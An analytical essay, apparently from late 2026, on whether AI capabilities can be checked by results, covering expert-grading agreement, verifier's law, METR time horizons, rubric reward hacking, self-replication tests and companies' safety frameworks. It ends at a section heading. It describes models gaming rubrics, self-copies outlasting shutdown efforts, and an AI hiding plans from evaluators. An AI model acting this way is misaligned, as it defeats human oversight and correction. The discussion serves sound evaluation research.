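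For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI's work with a human's without knowing which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognizable styles and Grok's work sometimes included its own name.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the AI's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's and ½ for a tie. They defined the agreement between two graders as

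agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

and found an average of 71%. Graders who tossed coins would reach 50%, and graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would reach 56%. The experts therefore agreed more than chance would produce, but far from perfectly. If there are no ties, the calculation used earlier for research proposals implies that each grader recognizes the better work about 82% of the time, so a model that did better than the human on every task would win only about 82% of its comparisons.

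Scores have risen to about that level. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures include ties, so they can exceed 82%. Agreement might rise if AI work became obviously better, but unless it does, the test can hardly show further progress. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human's work with work from increasingly strong models, so that scores never reach a maximum. This works only if graders can still tell which of two excellent products is better.

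The graders also rewarded appearance. Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A prompt consisting mostly of formatting checks, combined with picking the best of four attempts, raised GPT-5's win rate by about five percentage points. Better slides may justify a higher mark for a strategy paper as a piece of work, but they don't improve the strategy it recommends.

Win rates also weight all losses equally. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning that the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons outright, so catastrophic failures made up less than 2% of all tasks. That rate might be tolerable for presentations that a manager will check, but it would be far too high for advice on whether to start a war.

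More recent scores don't compare models directly with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives ratings from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in which models compete against each other on the same 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of judges and a scale that sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, according to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. By the Elo formula used in chess, it should score about 82% against the DeepSeek model, but that figure doesn't show how it compares with a lawyer.

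An earlier version of the scale reportedly included human experts, rated at about 1000, and used three AI models as judges, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. GPT-5.5 was rated 1494, which would imply a score of about 94% against the experts, compared with the 84.9% that OpenAI had reported with ties included. The AI judges may be more generous to AI work than human experts are, but the gap could also reflect the different tools the models ran with. RAND warns that AI judges can be biased and can disagree with experts, particularly in specialized fields. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and did worse on the work of OpenAI's stronger models.

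Even a perfect grader would judge only the document. One retail executive said the tasks resembled work such as forecasting revenue and analyzing competitors, but the grading doesn't check whether the revenue forecasts turn out to be right. The tasks also come with most of the necessary context, whereas a minister's advisers often have to start by discovering that the minister has asked the wrong question. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had difficulty working out what was needed.

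### When better advice looks wrong

In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, told his colleagues to wash their hands in a chlorine solution before they examined women in labour. The death rate among mothers in his clinic fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many leading doctors still rejected the advice, because it contradicted their theories of disease and Semmelweis couldn't explain why it worked. A panel of the best experts of the time might well have rated the advice poorly.

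Graders can give high marks to advice that is plausible but bad. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case with a correct answer that required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60–70% of those who used GPT-4. Yet graders gave the GPT-4 users' written recommendations higher marks on average.

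These two errors can make a brilliant adviser and a poor one look the same. Suppose each agrees with a panel of experts on 80 of 100 decisions with two options. On the other 20, the brilliant adviser is right 15 times and the poor one five times. Both score 80% for agreement, but the brilliant adviser is right ten more times than the experts and the poor one ten fewer.

A tester who can observe outcomes should therefore concentrate on decisions where the AI and the government's experts disagree. About 29 disagreements would be enough to tell an adviser who is right 75% of the time from one who is right half the time. If they disagree on one decision in five, the test would take about 145 decisions, or 36 years at four a year. The government would also sometimes have to follow the AI against its own experts' advice, or it would never see the outcomes of the AI's advice in those cases.

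Asking an AI adviser for predictions that will resolve soon would be more useful than asking it to explain its reasons to a panel, because AI models are so persuasive that a panel's change of mind would show only that the AI was convincing. An adviser that says a tax will raise employment within three years could also say what should happen to job advertisements within three months. If the early predictions were wrong, the government would have a reason to reconsider the plan, though correct ones would not prove that the plan is good.

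### What small decisions can show about large ones

Semmelweis could show a clear result because his clinic delivered several thousand babies a year. Much of what organizations call strategy also consists of frequent decisions, such as which products to discount or which customers to call. A retailer can test an AI on these decisions without understanding its reasons, by randomly assigning half of them to the AI and half to its managers. If 60% of the AI's decisions meet a sales target and 50% of the managers' do, the retailer needs about 390 decisions per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 100 decisions a week, the test takes eight weeks.

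Governments can do something similar when a policy can start in some places before others. In the late 1990s, Mexico introduced cash payments to poor families who kept their children in school, and randomly chose 320 villages to start early and 186 to wait. An AI could propose changes to such a programme, and the government could test them against officials' proposals in the same way. Such tests check policy advice by results, but they take years and cover only policies that can vary from village to village.

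Success in these tests is good evidence about the next decision of the same kind, but weaker evidence about a larger one, partly because size can change the effect. A shop that cuts prices may win customers from its neighbours, but if every shop in the country follows the same advice, none gains an advantage. Rivals also respond to large moves when they would ignore small ones. A retailer's AI might choose thousands of discounts well and still be wrong about whether to buy a competitor, because the results of those discounts don't show how regulators or the competitor's staff would react to a purchase.

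Testers can sometimes break a large decision into parts and check some of them. For example, before a government introduces a carbon tax, they can check an AI's estimate of how much less people drive when petrol becomes more expensive against data from past price changes. But whether the tax will survive the next election, and whether other countries will copy it, may matter more to the climate. The government has few past cases to learn from on either question, so it has to decide whose opinion to trust.

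## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to the rest

A minister who can't check an AI's advice about an alliance might trust it because the same AI proves theorems and breaks codes. Employers make a similar inference when they hire graduates with good exam results for jobs that involve no exams, and it works moderately well because some of the same abilities help with both. The inference is riskier for AI, because developers train their models intensively on tasks that a computer can score. A model may therefore do better on those tasks than its general ability would suggest, as a pupil does on an exam she was coached for.

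### Verifier's law

Wei bases what he calls verifier's law on his list of properties that make a task easy to verify. He predicts that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose because verifiability has no unit, but the mechanism behind the law is clear.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and gets a score each time. Training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored above average. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, scoring 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. A company can repeat this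 millions of times with maths problems whose answers it knows, but it can't do the same with foreign policy, where the score may not be known for 20 years.

Experts could supply the scores instead, but their grades are slow and noisy. In the TASTE study, AI safety researchers comparing pairs of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time before discussion. If one proposal in each pair is better and the researchers' errors are independent, each researcher picks it about 62% of the time. That is 24 percentage points more often than they pick the worse one (62 − 38), compared with 100 points for a perfect check. Training would need roughly 17 times as many graded attempts to get an equally reliable signal (1/0.24² ≈ 17). More grades would not remove the mistakes experts share, and the model would learn those too.

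Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks proposed so far were easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. This supports only half of the law because, as Wei says, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few cases that could show whether AI does worse on tasks that are hard to verify.

Wei expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. But skills learned on verifiable tasks might carry over. Noticing a gap in an argument is useful in both a proof and a policy paper, so a model trained on proofs might get better at policy. Nobody could measure by how much. A developer could estimate this transfer by excluding one checkable skill, such as forecasting, from training and then testing whether it improves anyway. The result would be good evidence about transfer to forecasting, but weaker evidence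 about transfer to diplomacy, which may depend on different skills.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR's best-known measure rates models by the length of the tasks they can do. People and models attempt the same tasks, and METR measures difficulty by the time people need. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In the original data, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every four months.

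Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks as well as open-ended ones that require the kind of judgment AI research needs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

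Models also had to design new evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at this, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". METR adds in the same report that its staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both statements can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful. The models have improved, but two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

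METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast in a single model, Mythos 5, which it tested in June. The model completed some hard software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. TasteVal would not have exposed the poor choice of measures, because it gives models a score to raise.

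Even on checkable tasks, time horizons are less exact than a smooth curve suggests. METR often knows only roughly how long a task takes a human. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for this uncertainty and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of growth is therefore more trustworthy than the horizons themselves, unless METR recruited better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

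AI time horizons can double at a steady rate without task difficulty rising steadily. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

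Reports that AI progress is speeding up mostly concern checkable tasks too. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", which leaves open how much better it is at other tasks.

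### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The tasks researchers give their AI agents in their normal work are closer to what people want than benchmark tasks are, because nobody chose them for being easy to score. On 18 November, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete such tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures in the first two rows below, and the last two rows are rough calculations from those figures.

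| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at which agents would succeed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at which agents would succeed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation assumes that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, an assumption similar to the one in METR's method. In October the odds were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 for the longer ones, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. Raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 takes about 3.4 halvings of the length, from the shorter tasks' typical 2.8 hours to 16 minutes.

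On these figures, the 50% length doubled about every five months, slightly slower than METR's four months, while the 80% length hardly grew. Agents became much more likely to complete a long task but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% row is weak evidence by itself because it extrapolates from results on tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a similar result with more data. He compares the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from benchmark scores. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks imply a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to selection, because benchmarks that a computer can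 score tend to contain clear-cut tasks and leave out the messiness of real work.

This is probably part of the explanation, but an 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers hand over are impossible as described, perhaps because a file is missing. An agent would then have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, so even an agent with no weakness in judgment would look worse on real work than on benchmarks. There is also no human baseline, and a new colleague who received the same instructions and wasn't allowed to ask questions might fail many of these tasks too. Naam's figures are still the better guide to how much unsupervised work agents can do today, since real work includes badly described tasks.

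The improvement since March is also uncertain, because researchers changed which tasks they delegated. If agents in March had succeeded at 46% of one half of the shorter tasks and none of the other half, researchers could have raised the success rate from 23% to 46% just by doing the second half themselves.

Success also varies between kinds of work in ways that verifier's law doesn't fully explain. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Inference code is fairly easy to test, because an engineer can measure whether it runs faster and still gives the same answers. Agents may fail because the tasks are long and difficult, or because OpenAI's engineers reject working code for other reasons, as the maintainers did in METR's study of software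 patches.

The evidence on research judgment consists mostly of opinions. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still decided which ideas and results to pursue. The researchers interviewed for the November report criticized the agents' judgment, according to The Rundown AI. They said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that human researchers would keep their lead in ideas. These accounts suggest that agents' ideas are getting better, though nobody can know how soon the researchers would have had the same insights without Codex.

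### Progress below the pass mark

Models could be improving at research even if every idea they propose is still too weak to use, and a researcher who looks only at those ideas could miss the improvement. An informal experiment shows how this could happen. Twelve language models released over about three years, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to write code reproducing a 2018 experiment in which two programs debate what a handwritten digit is. The debaters, one of which argues for a wrong answer, take turns revealing pixels to a judge. The judge is a small neural network that sees only six pixels before it decides.

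Almost every attempt before GPT-5 produced code that failed to reproduce the experiment, so the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The author also counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met, and by that count the models had been improving since GPT-3.5. Some of the later attempts failed because of small mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying debater cooperate with the honest one.

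Steady gains can produce such a jump when an attempt must meet every requirement to succeed, as in the earlier example of a ten-step weapons project. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful is therefore compatible with rapid progress, and the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" suggests such progress.

But this was a single task with a known answer. The author could list 14 requirements because other people had already done the experiment and described it. Nobody can write such a list for a good research question before knowing where the question leads. The result shows that AI can make progress that a pass/fail verdict doesn't reflect, but not that it is making progress on every task it still fails.

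### Turning expert judgment into a score

Developers don't have to rely on transfer alone. They can also train models directly on open-ended tasks by using rubrics. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe how the most detailed rubrics divide quality into small points, each of which a grader marks as met or not met. An AI model can then apply the rubric to as many answers as the training needs, although it may apply it wrongly. The score is

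score = (weight of desired features present + weight of undesired features absent) / total weight

Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the correct dose of a medicine, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that explains when to see a doctor but mentions neither the dose nor antibiotics scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the model adds a false claim about cold baths, the score is still 0.5, because no rubric item covers them.

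This kind of training can work. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write better short stories, using an unchanged copy of the model as the judge. The judge compared the new stories in pairs, which is easier than scoring each one. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest, so the model had less time to learn how to exploit any one of them. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

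The human verdict is good evidence because readers took no part in the training and stories are largely meant to please them. When Motwani and colleagues used a fixed rubric instead, the training score rose almost to its maximum, but the share of comparisons the model won did not consistently improve. Their method also raised the model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by 14.6%. This gain is harder to interpret because HealthBench scores answers with rubrics written by doctors.

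### Higher scores and worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways that training on rubrics can go wrong. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, then used three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge the results.

A model can exploit a grader that applies the rubric badly. When GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, graded answers to medical questions, three judges unanimously rejected 39% of the points that the model being trained had newly gained early in training, and 65% by the end. About a third of all the wrongly awarded points were for answers that met only one of two requirements in the rubric. With a much better grader, the judges rejected only 15–21% of the new points, and the share didn't rise during training.

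A model can also exploit the rubric itself, and a better grader can't prevent that. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three judges to compare answers from the medical model trained with the better grader against the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed when they judged without the rubric.

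| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on including things, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is easy, but listing every way it could mislead is nearly impossible. The trained model wrote much longer answers, which contained more factual claims and more false ones. The rubrics' weighting could explain this and fits the data, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by changing the weights and training again.

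The judges were also AI models, so their verdict without the rubric isn't ground truth. They had agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but only when marking single items. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained the model only once in each setting, so another run might have given somewhat different numbers. But the results moved in the same direction in all four main runs. Even in the most favourable run, on science questions, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons when the judges had no rubric.

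A developer who reported only the rubric score would have announced clear progress. A second rubric might not have revealed the problem either. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate test, kept rising until the end of training, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Like the training rubric, HealthBench gives most of its weight to things an answer should contain. A useful independent check has to be a different kind of measure from the training score, as the human readers' choice between two stories was.

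Training on rubrics also makes transfer harder to measure. If a company has never trained a model to write policy memos, a higher score on a memo rubric is some evidence that skill has carried over from other tasks. Once the company trains on such rubrics, the score will rise whether or not the advice improves. The company can still ask experts to compare the memos without a rubric, as long as the experts can recognize the better advice. The three judges could probably see that the medical answers had become worse because they knew more medicine than the small model that wrote them.

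## Which dangerous capabilities can be checked by results

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before experts have learned to recognize superhuman advice, so they pick particular dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each, and look for evidence that a model has crossed it. The table lists six of these abilities, roughly from easiest to hardest to check by results.

| Ability | Outcome that would show it | Delay | Can evaluators test it safely? | Who decides when they can't | What a pass proves | What a failure proves |
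|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The model takes over a defended network | Hours to weeks | Yes, on copies of real systems | Security experts | It can break into systems like the copy | Little about other targets or further attempts |
| Operating and copying itself | Copies keep running while people try to stop them | Hours for one copy, months for survival | Only on closed networks | Evaluators, who estimate how the real internet differs | It can get past the defences in the test | It has a weak point, which better tools might fix |
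| Persuasion and manipulation | People vote, pay or decide differently | Minutes for an opinion, years for a relationship | Yes, in short conversations | Social scientists | It can influence strangers in a chat | Little about months of contact |
| Automated AI research | Models improve faster with the same staff and computers | Months | Partly, because a positive result is itself the danger | The company and outside evaluators | The acceleration has begun | Little, because results lag behind research |
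| Biological weapons | A working weapon | Months or years | No, only harmless parts | Biologists and the company | It can help with the harmless part | A lot, if every weapon requires that part |
| Long-range strategy for gaining power | Lasting control of a company or country | Years | No, only in games | Nobody with a record of judging such plans | It can win under the game's rules | Almost nothing |

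Hacking is the easiest dangerous capability to check by results, because testing an attack on a copy of the target is nearly as good as testing it on the target itself. Nobody had to grade Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme, since the official software accepted the forged signatures. Persuasion experiments give almost as clear results, but only for short conversations. A working weapon would also be a clear result, but nobody is allowed to build one, and a trial with 153 novices was too small to rule out that AI more than doubled their success rate.

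Companies that use AI in their research are already running the decisive test of automated research. But if the danger is that models improve faster than people can supervise them, a clear result would come only once that was already happening. Smaller tests such as TasteVal can give earlier warning but cover only part of a researcher's work. Strategy is the hardest capability to check by results, because telling a good adviser from a useless one could take about 194 independent decisions, and an AI that wanted power would have a reason to hide its plan.

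### Tests of self-copying

A model that could copy itself to other computers and pay for them would be hard to switch off. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open models had started separate working copies of themselves, Meta's in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Such a copy can be checked by sending it a question and seeing whether it answers. But the models already had access to their own files and to a computer that could run them, so the trials left out the steps at which a real escape would be most likely to fail.

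RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, covers more of those steps. It tests whether a model can obtain money and computing power, get its own weights off a server, install them elsewhere and keep the copy running. For 15 of the 20 kinds of task, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts would meet it. The models could rent computers from cloud providers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now old, so its results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

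One copy is not enough for a model to escape control if people can find it and shut it down. In an invented example, each copy has a 30% chance per week of setting up another, and people shut down 40% of copies per week. The expected number of copies then falls by 10% a week, so ten copies almost certainly disappear within a year. If a better model raises the copying rate to 50%, the expected number grows by 10% a week, and ten copies become about 1,400 in a year. Evaluators can estimate the copying rate on a closed network, but experts have to guess the shutdown rate because it depends on how hard cloud companies and governments would look for copies.

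Anthropic had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself in 2023, but replaced it the next year with a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the ability at the original level would not have required stricter safeguards. A test can show that a model copied itself, but people still have to decide how much that matters.

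### What the frameworks track

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest listed on its website on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. The table compares these two with Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

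| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | Tracked | Tracked | Named risk |
| Biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked | Tracked | Named risk |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025 | Tracked | Named risk |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Tracked | Possible source of risk |
| Operating and copying itself | No threshold | Under research | No separate level | Possible source of risk |
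| Undermining human control | Threshold for sabotage | Under research | Exploratory levels | Named risk |
| Long-range strategy | No threshold | Partly, under research | No separate level | Possible source of risk |

Most of these thresholds describe what a model could do rather than a test score, so someone has to judge whether its scores are high enough. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers should make a strong argument for safety instead. The EU code asks companies to define measurable levels for each named risk. This is fairly easy for hacking, but there is no agreed measure of how close a model is to escaping human control.

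Expert judgment plays a part even in decisions about a model's hacking abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. OpenAI reserves that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Evaluators can test a model on copies of such systems, but not on live ones such as a working power grid.

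Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers models that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly use their access to make a later catastrophe more likely. The evidence for it includes tests of ability, monitoring of the models' work, signs of whether they tend to deceive people, and real incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

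The frameworks differ most on persuasion. OpenAI tracked it from 2023 until 2025, then left it to usage rules such as a ban on political campaigning. OpenAI's revised framework tracks only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Researchers can measure persuasion in short conversations, so OpenAI presumably thought it failed one of the other criteria. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, with a threshold based on whether a model can substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. The difference is smaller in practice than it looks in the table, because OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU code, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation.

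### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Deciding whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on interpreting ambiguous evidence. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. This second condition also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

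METR evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that they did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

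| Evidence | Speed relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, including other companies' models | 1.4 |
| An indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

The index combines each model's scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with the best models already scoring close to the maximum.

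The choice of baseline matters too. METR compared the recent pace with Anthropic's pace over the previous year and a half, which may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with Anthropic's fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. If that was 1.2 times METR's baseline, a pace 1.9 times METR's baseline would be only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier pace, well short of a doubling.

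METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Nobody can observe how much progress Anthropic would have made that year without AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. Publishing it might not settle the question, because much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations", according to METR.

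Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This is compatible with a doubling of progress, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and better methods make it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would then be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, the methods must become 27 times as effective, which is three triplings instead of one. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes

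3² = 9 times as much labour.

Cotra estimates that researchers would need to work about four to nine times as fast at first, and perhaps ten times as fast now, because the easier ideas have been found. Agreement with the polls is only weak support, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample and question framing.

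Counts of code have similar problems. Anthropic's staff contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from this that AI had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagreed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

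An experiment can measure part of the speedup by results. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is stronger evidence than an opinion poll, but the experiment compared two models rather than work with and without AI, and it used a task with a clear score.

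Anthropic and METR did not fully agree on whether the threshold had been crossed. In August, Anthropic said it had not, but was less confident than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded on 6 November that the threshold had been crossed.

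Three days later, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second about the company's research as a whole. Acting on expectations is sensible when benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them. But outsiders would then have to check a forecast, and Anthropic has not published enough of the evidence for them to do so.

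Forecasts about this question have not been very reliable. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In the biology trial, by contrast, experts had expected AI to help more than it did. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

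### Three views of which abilities matter

Biological weapons show that a concrete harm can be impossible to test for, so the most harmful abilities aren't necessarily the most checkable. The opposing view is that they are, because harm is a concrete result. For example, a model can't seize a power grid without breaking into computers or getting someone to let it in, and evaluators can test both. OpenAI's framework comes closest to this view in practice, since it tracks only dangers that it can measure. That keeps the framework manageable, but the size of a danger doesn't depend on whether it can be measured.

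The opposite view is that the abilities that would decide whether humans lose control of AI are the hardest to check by results. Linch's concerns about persuasion fit this view, because he worries most about influence that takes far longer than an experiment. Manheim's argument also fits, because no contest measures the ability to gain power the way a chess match measures skill at chess. Anthropic's policy adds that an AI able to deceive its evaluators might also manipulate the evidence about its abilities.

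This view may overrate strategy, since even a brilliant planner can achieve little without money, computers or helpers. Strategy also includes forecasting and persuasion, which people can check by results. But an AI that already has money, computers and helpers could depend mainly on its judgment about when and how to use them.

A third view is that a dangerous plan needs both abilities that can be checked by results and abilities that only experts can judge, so testing the first kind can limit the danger. In a 2025 paper, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a version of this view, arguing that a model can't secretly work against its developers unless it can get around their oversight and understand its own situation. They built 16 tests of these two abilities and argued that a model that fails them is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm in this way. Anthropic's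 policy similarly allows an early case for safety to "rely heavily on capability limitations".

### Whether one missing ability would stop a plan

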